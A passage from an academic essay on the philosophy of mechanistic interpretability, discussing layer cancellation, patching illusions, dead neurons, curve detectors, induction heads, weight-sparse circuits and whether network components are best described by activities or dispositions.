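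Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found cancellation on a larger scale, without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they compared what successive layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exactly opposite ones). GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 Small may understate how common cancellation is in other models.

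Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution increased the next layer's opposition to it, which is evidence that the next layer responds to the first and doesn't just happen to differ from it. In many of the directions that mattered most, the next layer cancelled an added unit almost exactly, but in others it reinforced the addition.

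They suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds features for several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones. If they are right, "this layer adds feature X" can be true even though X has little influence beyond the next layer. To predict the output, a researcher also needs to know what the next layer does.

### Patching illusions

An intervention can also produce an effect in a way that the intact network never would. Suppose a layer has two neurons, u, which varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, and v, which has an output weight of 3 but is inactive on every input. A researcher patches only the diagonal direction, which weights u and v equally, from a source run into a base run. The source vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) along the diagonal and (1, −1) across it, so the patch inserts (1, 1).

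| Run | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with the diagonal patched | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron u has the information but doesn't affect the output, and neuron v affects the output but never receives the information. The diagonal direction only appears to carry information from input to output, because it differs between the two inputs and patching it changes the output. Patching both neurons completely shows that this appearance is misleading, since the output stays at 0.

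This resembles a mimic because the expected effect occurs even though the direction has no disposition to pass the information on in the intact network. The resemblance is imperfect in two ways. First, in Lewis's example, striking the styrofoam dish brings the man who tears it apart, whereas here the experimenter supplies a state that no input would produce. Second, v really is disposed to add 3 to the output when its activation is 1. The patch shows that this conditional about v is true, but it is a mistake to treat the conditional as an explanation of how the network responds to its inputs.

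Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can also create combinations of activations that no input could produce. They recommend keeping interventions close to normal operation, for example by avoiding zero ablation or holding the final rescaling fixed. This reduces the risk of an illusion but leaves untested some dispositions that only an unusual state would reveal.

### Neurons that never fire

Some components are inactive on every input tested. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined the OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly 0. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at 0 across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. The layers with many such "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network.

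Voita and colleagues note that dead neurons may be impossible to activate or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. We can sometimes tell which from the weights. Suppose the model normalises the vector entering a layer to length 64, and a neuron's input weight vector has length 0.5. The dot product of the two vectors is then at most 32. With a bias of −40, the neuron can never fire. With a bias of −20, some vectors would activate it, but perhaps no text produces any of them.

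If no permitted vector can activate the neuron, it contributes nothing under any input, and we can leave it out of an explanation. If some permitted vector could activate it but no text would, its disposition matters only to people who intervene on the activations. If rare text does activate it, it has a role that did not appear in the sample.

The last possibility is realistic for these layers, where Voita and colleagues also found many neurons that respond only to one word and its variants, including 5,351 in the 66-billion-parameter model. If the word were very rare, such a neuron would look dead in most samples. Other neurons were active only at the first few positions in a text, regardless of its content, so they would also look dead in a sample that left out those positions.

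Finding that a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens also limits its possible firing rate less than it seems to. If the tokens were independent, a neuron that fired on average once every 7 million tokens would have about a 6% chance of never firing in such a sample. Over a billion tokens, it would fire about 140 times.

### The range of a claim

The description in each of these cases holds under some conditions and fails under others. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state those conditions as part of the claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question: whether an activation goes together with a behaviour, whether changing the activation changes the behaviour, and whether a change would have altered the result in one particular case. Evidence that answers one question does not automatically answer the next.

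Suppose that altering a layer's activations makes a model refuse more harmful requests on a set of test prompts. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, this result doesn't show that the same intervention would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They ask researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, which rival explanations the evidence can't distinguish between, and when the result should hold in new cases.

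One of their illustrations uses a disposition, magnetism. Two iron filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a component depends on which interactions they try.

Researchers have a network's weights, so they can calculate a component's response to any vector. These calculations can support claims about a single head or neuron in isolation. For example, the test of what name movers would copy needed no complete prompts. Claims about how a component behaves on text are much harder to support this way, because earlier layers determine which vectors reach the component and later layers determine what happens to its output. Nobody can check the effects of these layers for every possible prompt.

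The name circuit has been tested under a fairly narrow range of conditions. *Case Study*, an assessment of the circuit on a website about validity in interpretability, notes that Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing the circuit also damages unrelated abilities. Citing work by Miller and colleagues, it reports that the circuit's score falls from 87% to below 50% under other methods of ablation. A circuit chosen because it reproduces correct answers might also omit whatever causes wrong ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the published groups of heads explain the model's mistakes too, using 60,000 prompts on which GPT-2 Small makes 640 errors.

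None of these works specifies how stable a component's behaviour must be to count as a disposition, but one can infer a limit from the philosophical accounts. Allowing no exceptions would be too strict, since even the name movers fail the copying test for some names. Manley and Wasserman's account requires only that the behaviour occur in a suitable proportion of cases, which head 10.7 could meet on web text. A claim can also include the state of other components in the stimulus condition, as claims about the backup heads must.

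At the other extreme, the claim "this head copies names in some contexts" is almost uninformative, because an average head passes the copying test for some names. An experimenter who can set activations freely could also make many heads appear to copy names.

Between these extremes, a description attributes a disposition only if someone can identify the stimulus condition without first checking whether the effect occurred. "Head 0.10 attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name" is narrower than the original label, but it still makes predictions about untested names and sentences that could be false. If researchers instead excluded every prompt on which the claim failed, it would eventually cover only the prompts on which it had already succeeded, and would record the head's activities rather than attribute a disposition to it.

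## What changes when components are learned rather than designed

Researchers had to run experiments after training to find out when a head such as 0.10 responds and what it then does. When an engineer designs a component, these things are stated in advance. For example, a programmer might write a routine that closes lists in computer code, adding "]" after a simple list and "]]" after a list inside another list. The specification defines what the routine is for, which inputs it must handle and what counts as an error, and anyone can test the routine against it.

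A learned component has no design document that states its purpose and lists its expected inputs. The loss is the nearest thing to a stated purpose, but it scores the output of the whole network, not of each component. The training data serve as the list of inputs, although nobody chose them with a particular neuron in mind, and users may type things that the data never contained. A high loss on an example shows that the network got it wrong, but not which component, if any, caused the error.

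### The curve detectors and their copy

Researchers have rebuilt one learned circuit by hand, which makes it a good case for comparing learned and designed components. The circuit detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah and his colleagues explained its curve neurons. The team first generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.) They then traced the connections backwards from the curve neurons. Filters for edges at a particular angle feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into curve detectors.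 The circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

The neurons might instead have detected a few particular curved objects. To rule this out, the team showed the network artificial curves and found that the responses did not depend on fill or colour. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-made neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of curve radii and orientations.

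Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should study them as they would study organisms, and not merely as technical artefacts. Programmers choose the layers, the loss and the learning algorithm, but they don't usually anticipate the roles that components take on. Methods that explain one output at a time don't reveal those roles. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. The discovery of neurons that respond to both pictures and written words explains this mistake, whereas highlighting the label as the important part of the image does not. Biologists already have strategies for finding such components, including dividing a capacity into simpler ones, locating each of them and testing the result by intervention.

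The hand-built copy shows that building curves out of lines works, and that the team understood the plan well enough to carry it out. Kästner and Crook call the copy a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. This seems too strong, because a network with different intermediate steps could respond to curves in the same way, just as two different analyses of the absolute-difference network gave the same outputs. The evidence for the intermediate steps comes mainly from the learned weights that the team traced.

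Curve detectors were also a favourable case. *Curve Detectors* explains that they seemed a modest step beyond edge filters, which researchers widely agree often form in the first layer, and that artificial curves are easy to generate. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* is better evidence that the approach can find roles researchers did not expect. It describes 15 neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Examining individual neurons still left gaps in the set of curve detectors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find further detectors that filled gaps in the set.

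One objection to the comparison with organisms is that biologists still do not understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study. Researchers know the architecture, the training data and every weight, can make any intervention precisely, and can build systems that are easier to analyse. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a similar point about training, where researchers can record every weight and gradient, and the difficulty comes from complexity rather than hidden facts. These replies make the project more plausible and support borrowing biologists' methods of discovery. They also limit the comparison, because the hand-built copy is closer to an engineer's test than a biologist's.

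### Three accounts of function

The learned curve detectors and the copy have similar dispositions but different origins, so they separate three accounts of what a part is for.

On the first account, a part's function is what its designer intended it to do. The copy's neurons have the function of detecting curves because the researchers set their weights to do that. The people who built InceptionV1 wanted it to classify images but had no intentions about the learned neurons. On Cummins's causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, regardless of anyone's intentions. The learned neurons contribute to classifying images, whereas a copy running by itself would contribute only to indicating curves.

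*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the selected-effect account, on which a trait's function is the effect of earlier traits of the same type that explains why the trait was selected in the recent past. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the selection may be natural selection or a similar process. Philosophers have already applied this approach to networks. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory uses one version of it to analyse the vectors that an algorithm learns for words, and argues that part of what they represent is the contexts in which the words appear.

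| Account | Learned curve detector | Hand-built copy |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | No function | Detecting curves |
| Causal role | Its contribution to classifying images | Indicating curves, if it runs by itself |
| Selected effect | Detecting curves, if training counts as selection | No function, since no selection process preserved it |

A researcher who had only the weights of two identical detectors could not tell which one was designed. On the first and third accounts, therefore, a component's dispositions alone do not determine its function.

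### Whether gradient descent is selection

Philosophers developed the selected-effect account for organisms, so it must be adapted somewhat to apply to training. In natural selection, variants exist side by side and some leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent instead changes a single set of weights. Nothing reproduces, and nearby alternative weights never exist unless the method moves to them.

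But a part's past effects do help explain its present weights. Take the neuron with activation a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2), which adds 3a to the output. Suppose the output for (1, 1) should be 4. The network produces 3, and the slope of the squared error with respect to the output weight is

2 × (output − target) × a = 2 × (3 − 4) × 1 = −2

With a step size of 0.1, the output weight rises from 3 to 3.2. On (0, 1), the activation is 0, so the slope is 0 and the weight stays the same, however large the network's error. The neuron's input weights and bias stay the same too, because a tiny change in them would leave it inactive. Training therefore changes this neuron only on examples that activate it.

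Gradient descent qualifies as selection if a function requires only that a part's earlier effects explain why it is as it is, but not if a function requires competition between variants that actually existed. The first requirement seems more important for explaining what a part is for, since competition matters mainly because it makes a part's survival depend on its effects.

Even on this generous reading, selected effects cover only some of a neuron's dispositions. After the step above, the neuron would add 6.4 to the output for (0, 4) instead of 6. If (0, 4) never occurs in training, this change is a by-product, like the sound of the heart. A model's response to any prompt that resembles nothing in its training data is also a by-product.

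The reference to the recent past causes a further difficulty. Once a network gets nearly every training example right, the slopes are close to 0 and the weights barely change. Natural selection maintains a working heart by removing worse variants that actually arise, but late in training we can often say only that gradient descent would have corrected a weight if it had drifted.

### The case for including training history

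If a part's function depends on its history, a researcher who studies only the finished network may get the function wrong. Naomi Saphra makes a broader argument of this kind in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. Her title refers to methods that study a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares some components to the human tailbone, which has lost its original use. Early in training, language models resemble n-gram models, which predict the next word from the last few, and later they show more complex linguistic patterns. Parts that served the early strategy could remain after the model has stopped relying on it.

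In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to stop such neurons from developing, performance improved. A neuron's strong response to a single class therefore does not show that the classifier needs it.

Saphra argues that ablation, a common way to distinguish parts that matter from leftovers, can mislead. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the reason may simply be that the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts. She recommends also checking whether a structure and an ability appear together during training. For example, one kind of language model developed an internal structure and then quickly improved on certain difficult points of grammar.

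Saphra accepts in The Gradient that causal claims require interventions, and that simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, can be made without observing training. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that what belongs in an explanation depends on the question. They discuss networks as models of vision, where a scientist may claim that the brain processes images in similar stages without claiming that it learned them in the same way. Likewise, the final weights and the input are enough to explain how a head produced an output, but not why the network has that head. Training history is part of the explanation of why the network has the head, and it can also provide evidence about how the head produced the output without being part of that explanation.

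Calling a component vestigial implies that it was once used and no longer is. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies the term to two attention heads in a small transformer. Removing either one changed the loss by less than 0.0001. The matrices that determine what these heads would add to the stream were about as large as those of active heads, but later weights masked their outputs. This shows that the heads are unused, but not that the network ever used them. A head that never became useful could look the same at the end of training, and only earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) could distinguish the two cases.

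### How induction heads form

Induction heads are the best-known evidence from training. As in the name circuit, they depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers. If a text contains "Mrs Quill" and later "Mrs" again, the two kinds of head together make "Quill" more likely to come next. This lets a model continue a pattern that first occurs in the prompt, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

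*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form during a short phase in training when in-context learning improves abruptly. The phase did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it developed in the same way when the researchers trained some small models on different data. On a paragraph from *Harry Potter*, the model became worse after this phase at predicting a token when the token before it had earlier been followed by something else. An induction head raises the probability of the earlier continuation whether or not it is correct this time, and training keeps the head because this helps on average.

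Timing alone does not prove that the heads caused the improvement, since both could result from some other change in the network. But *Case Study* rates the account of induction heads as the field's strongest mechanistic claim, because ablation, analysis of the weights and observation of training all support it. The paper also notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of intervention methods.

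*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked how induction heads formed during training in two-layer transformers that had to use labels given in the prompt. It measured a head's "induction strength" as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. Induction heads emerged as the loss fell suddenly to nearly 0, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

The same experiment provides a clearer example of a leftover than the unused heads. The direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output helped lower the loss at earlier checkpoints, but cutting it at the end of training reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The network had stopped relying on this direct effect, though it may still have relied on the heads, which could influence the answer through the second layer. The old effect would not count as the heads' function under a selected-effect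 account based only on the recent past.

Researchers can sometimes derive when a part forms, rather than only observe it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the prompt length. Such a result explains why a network has a part, though so far only in a setting much simpler than a real language model.

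A network that learned modular addition shows that a sudden change in performance can hide gradual development. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. The final network represents each number as an angle and combines angles with identities such as

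cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Adding angles produces a remainder automatically, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Nanda and colleagues measured this mechanism at different points in training and found that it was growing before performance on new examples improved, and that training later removed the components that had memorised answers. So components that are no longer needed can disappear during training.

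### The same part in different models

Kästner and Crook expect findings about one network to transfer to others, partly because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently may converge on similar solutions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same part. Their components might perform the same function, develop at the same time, sit in similar positions, have the same relations to other components, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Engineers can check all five for a designed part in its blueprint, but researchers have to test each one separately for a learned part.

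Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. There were nine versions of each size, trained from different random seeds, which makes 36 models. He ran them on stories at 16 points in training and calculated, for each head h and each sentence of n tokens,

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention from token i to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, then R_h is 0.7.

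In all four sizes, the model's highest score began to rise around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in these highest scores. Larger models tended to develop the behaviour earlier and faster, and to reach higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes.

This regularity suggests that such heads exist because of the training task rather than an accident of the starting weights. Knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one, so training is likely to favour heads that provide it. But the curve follows the highest score at each point in training, and that score could come from different heads at different times. Trott also acknowledges that attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient to establish a function. Heads in all 36 models could attend to the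 previous token but contribute something different in each model.

### Compiled and weight-sparse transformers

Some components appear in many models without anyone seeming to have planned them, but a programmer can also specify components line by line. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns short programs written for the purpose into the weights of a transformer. The source program specifies what each component computes, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers the right answer, which they can rarely do with a trained network. But success on compiled networks does not guarantee success on trained ones, because the compiler places each operation where it will be easy to follow, and nothing in gradient descent favors such a placement.

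Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that pressure to training. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. This procedure resembles selection more than ordinary gradient descent does, since weights compete for a limited number of places. However, weights are kept for their size, which reflects their effect on the loss only indirectly.

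Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target while everything outside it stayed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

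One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive on either opening mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may also contribute to other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

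These networks fall between designed and learned ones. Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections but did not assign any neuron the job of detecting quotation marks. The results show that training can produce readable parts, but they do not show that ordinary training does. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect them to match the most capable systems.

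Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This is some evidence that the models share a representation, but Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

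A circuit can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network it comes from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated the main experiment on English text and again found mostly smaller circuits in sparse models. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". That circuit succeeded more than 95% of the time and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

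In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences whose two names differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When the genders matched, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Some nodes also responded to different things inside the circuit than they did in the full model. The post attributes these problems to the search procedure, not to sparse training. The circuits may have been less faithful because the post used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The results still show why a compiled network is a better test of a method. Comparing such a circuit with the compiled network's source program would reveal that the circuit was wrong.

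### Whether a learned part can malfunction

Another of Gao and colleagues' circuits does the job of the programmer's routine for closing lists. An attention head averages a signal for "[" over all the tokens so far. A later head compares the average with a threshold and makes "]]" more likely if the average is high enough. In the following made-up example, the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | "[" tokens | All tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
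|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

Gao and colleagues used their description of the circuit to predict both kinds of error, then confirmed that the full model made them. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

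It is harder to say whether the averaging head malfunctions on a long list. If a programmer had written "compute the average" and compiled it, the head would be working correctly, and the programmer would have been wrong to use an average to measure nesting. If the specification were "compute the nesting depth", the head would fail to meet it. The learned head has no specification, and the causal-role account provides no standard either, because on a long list the head does not contribute to closing the list correctly.

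The standard that the selected-effect account seems to offer faces what philosophers call the indeterminacy problem. The usual example is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Its ancestors survived because most such things were flies, so their history fits both "detects flies" and "detects small, dark, moving things". When the frog snaps at a pellet, it makes a mistake on the first description but not on the second. Similarly, if a higher average usually meant deeper nesting in the training data, the head's history fits both "measures nesting depth" and "averages opening brackets".

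The second description better predicts what the head will do, since it covers the long list and the stray brackets as well as the ordinary cases. We can use it and still say that the network makes an error on the long list, because the loss defines the right answer for the network's output, even though the head responds as it always has.

Damage is a clearer case of malfunction. Suppose a corrupted file sets the head's output weights to 0. The head then adds nothing to the stream, and on the causal-role account it no longer has a function in closing lists. On the selected-effect account it still has the function but fails to perform it, like a heart that has stopped. In a compiled network, engineers could detect this fault by comparing the weights with the source program. For a trained network, the only comparable standard is an earlier copy of the weights.

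## Activities, dispositions or both

Philosophers disagree about which is more basic, what a thing does or what it is disposed to do. One can also hold that an explanation needs both, or that the choice is only one of wording. Comparing a damaged network's stored weights with an earlier copy means comparing what the parts would do, since stored weights do nothing until the network runs. But the damage matters only because of what the parts do when it runs. Nobody seems to have argued the question in full for neural networks. The philosophers in the dispute wrote mostly about cells, drugs and chemical bonds, so applying their arguments to networks means reconstructing what they could say.

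### The argument from aspirin

The best-known argument for putting activities first comes from Machamer and colleagues. They argue against "substantivalists", their name for philosophers who describe the world in terms of things and properties alone and therefore speak of a thing's capacities or dispositions to act. They give Nancy Cartwright as an example. They reply that we have to identify what a thing does before we can identify its capacity. For instance, nobody knows that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without knowing that it relieves them.

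This argument draws a conclusion about mechanisms from a premise about knowledge. The premise is that people learn what a thing can do from what it does, and the conclusion is that a description of a mechanism has to include activities as well as the properties of its parts.

Networks seem to be a counterexample to the premise. The example neuron computes a = max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2) and adds 3a to the output. A researcher can tell from the file of weights alone that it would add 6 for the input (0, 4), even if nobody has run it. Elhage and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they calculated from a head's matrices which words it would copy. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a language model that receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. It describes this task as closer to reading a program than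 to observing a computation.

A defender of activities can reply that to get 6 from the numbers in the file, a person must know which operations the software applies to them and what those operations do, and multiplying and adding are activities. The premise also doesn't require each thing to act before anyone can know its capacities. A pharmacist knows that a tablet fresh from the factory relieves headaches because other tablets have done so. Similarly, a neuron that has never run belongs to a kind that engineers know well.

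This reply saves the premise, but the saved version gives little support to describing particular components by their activities. Engineers defined ReLU to turn −1 into 0, rather than discovering this by observation, and then checked that chips carry out the operation. The results of those checks are the same for every neuron, so they can't distinguish the example neuron from any other. Neurons differ in their weights, and a researcher can calculate the consequences. Aspirin is different because nobody can simply calculate its effect on a headache from its chemical formula.

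For larger components, the premise is more plausible. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by running GPT-2 Small on sentences containing names. When McDougall and colleagues looked for copy suppression in the weights of head 10.7, they already knew that the head lowered the logit of the correct name. They could in principle have started with the weights, but in practice they would not have known which of the head's many possible responses to look for, or which vectors it would receive from earlier layers.

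Even where the premise holds, the conclusion about mechanisms doesn't follow, because people can discover things in a different order from the one in which those things depend on each other. For example, a doctor may infer an infection from a patient's fever, although the infection causes the fever.

### Activities as the prior concept

Another argument, from *In Defence of Activities* (Illari and Williamson, 2013), is that any capacity is a capacity to do something in certain circumstances, so "the thing done is conceptually prior". Illari and Williamson also compare an inventory of the world that lists entities and activities with one that lists entities and capacities. They conclude that the first fits scientists' own descriptions better, helps understanding more, and posits less.

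It is hard to deny that describing a disposition requires the concept of the relevant activity, since "this head would copy a name" means nothing to someone who doesn't know what copying is. But a person who has the concept can understand the sentence even if no head has ever copied anything, and an engineer can specify a copying head before building one. Needing the concept therefore doesn't show that a record of activities could replace a description of the disposition.

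Researchers' own descriptions of networks give a mixed result. Rabiza describes image classifiers in terms of entities (such as filters and layers) and activities (such as convolution, ReLU and pooling, which merges the outputs of a group of neurons). Williams and colleagues also use the vocabulary of entities and activities.

Other researchers define components by a rule. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, extract parts from blocks of a weight matrix and define each part by three things: a direction v that triggers it, a direction u that it adds, and a strength σ. If h is the incoming vector, the standard mathematics gives the part's contribution as

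σ × (v · h) × u

If v · h is 2 and σ is 3, the part adds 6u, whether or not any text produces such an h. They write, "Identity is the weight rule". They still checked the parts on 16,384 tokens of text, so they used activities as evidence for a dispositional description. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly defines weight components by the features they respond to and the features they add, and uses these components to divide the name circuit in GPT-2 more finely.

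Illari and Williamson disagree with Machamer and colleagues' description of activities as the producers of change, because the mechanism that keeps the human body at 37°C works by preventing change. A network component could similarly hold a logit at 5 by cancelling whatever an earlier component adds. A record of the logit would show only that it stayed at 5. Saying that the component held it there implies that it would otherwise have moved. If activities include keeping things the same, describing them already involves claims about what would have happened otherwise.

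Illari and Williamson accept that activities have this wider scope. They think an adequate account must cover how things would have acted in different circumstances, and they explicitly do not argue that activities are real while capacities are merely potential. An activity in their sense therefore resembles a disposition much more than a log of one run does.

### Powers and their manifestations

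Those who treat dispositions as more basic than activities often speak of "powers", meaning dispositions that are real properties of things. The idea has also influenced mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright's work on capacities partly inspired Glennan's account of mechanisms. Piccinini (2017) states the view most directly in *Activities are Manifestations of Causal Powers*, where he holds that an activity occurs when a thing's powers encounter the partners they need to manifest. On his view, mechanisms contain only entities, their properties and their organisation.

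The example neuron shows why partners matter. On (1, 0) the weighted inputs sum to 2, which the bias cancels exactly, and on (0, 1) they sum to only 1. The neuron adds nothing in either case, but on (1, 1) it adds 3. Removing either input eliminates the whole 3, so crediting each input with the effect of its removal gives a total of 6. It is more accurate to say that each input has the power to activate the neuron with the other's help. Biologists face a similar problem when many genes influence one trait, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that accounts based on activities fail to make sense of such cases.

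Psillos and Ioannidis (2019) criticize activities on different grounds in *Mechanistic Causation*, arguing that if things have powers, then the powers produce change and activities are merely manifestations of those powers. When salt dissolves in water, the dissolving consists in the changes in the salt, so it does not cause them. One can say the same of an attention head that copies "Mary". The copying consists in adding a vector that raises the logit of "Mary", so it does not cause the head to add that vector. The head's weights and the vectors it receives cause the addition.

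Glennan objected that describing activities in terms of properties "reduces doing to having". Psillos and Ioannidis reply that bodies attract each other in virtue of having mass. Likewise, the example neuron adds 3 in virtue of having certain weights and receiving (1, 1), and that account seems complete.

They also doubt that every causal process involves something acting. Cells use energy to pump some molecules through their membranes, while other molecules diffuse through. Both processes are mechanisms, but only the first is active. A transformer's residual stream contains something like diffusion. A vector that one layer adds is still there several layers later if nothing cancels it, although no head or neuron does anything to keep it there. Someone who wanted an activity at every step would have to use a verb such as "carrying", even though the vector persists only because nothing interferes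 with it.

This criticism does not commit Psillos and Ioannidis to the existence of powers. They hold that mechanisms are networks of difference-making relations, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Using the history of scurvy prevention, they argue that evidence for a mechanism is just evidence for such relations. Their criticism therefore supports describing components by conditionals, but a researcher can state and test those conditionals without deciding whether a power makes them true.

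In 2011, Illari and Williamson argued against describing mechanisms with conditionals alone. Mechanistic explanations, they said, refer only to what happens in a limited region, whereas laws and counterfactuals involve other places or other possible worlds. They concluded that an account of mechanisms needs either powers or activities. Psillos and Ioannidis answer that scientists can locate a mechanism's parts in one region without settling what ultimately makes claims about those parts true. For a single neuron, the objection matters little in practice, because a researcher can check the conditionals using only the neuron's weights and bias.

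### Parts that do nothing

Idle components are the best case for dispositions. On (1, 0), the example neuron has an activation of 0, and so does a neuron with the same weights but a bias of −200. Only the first would add 3 on (1, 1). A description limited to activities so far leaves out that difference, as it does for the network that never runs. A defender of activities could say that both neurons are resting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the activities that such accounts recognise, but that would describe both neurons in the same way.

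This matters whenever people rely on a part that is rarely needed, such as a fuse. Suppose one component makes a model refuse requests for help making poison. The component contributes nothing to conversations about recipes or homework, so a researcher who recorded only those would leave it out of a description of the model. The model's owners would still be right to rely on it, even if it had never been needed.

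A component that has never been active often cannot help explain what the network has done, but its inactivity can be part of an explanation. For example, the output stayed at 0 on (1, 0) because the neuron's threshold was 2. With a threshold of 1, the neuron would have added 3.

### The opium objection

Dispositional explanations can sound empty. Hochstein gives the usual example: the generalisation that opium makes people fall asleep does not explain why it does. "This neuron responds to curves because it is a curve detector" seems just as empty.

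The sentence about the neuron implies that it responds to curvature rather than to a few objects that happen to be curved. The tests with artificial curves could have shown this to be false. But the sentence doesn't explain why the neuron responds to curvature.

According to Ioannidis and Psillos in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws*, the philosopher Rom Harré argued in the early 1970s that attributing a power to something combines two claims. The first is that the thing will do A under the right stimulus. The second is that it will do so because of its intrinsic nature, which is left unspecified. An explosive, for example, has the power to explode because of its chemical nature. Ioannidis and Psillos think it fair to complain that such a claim is incomplete as an explanation until someone gives the details. A description of the mechanism supplies those details.

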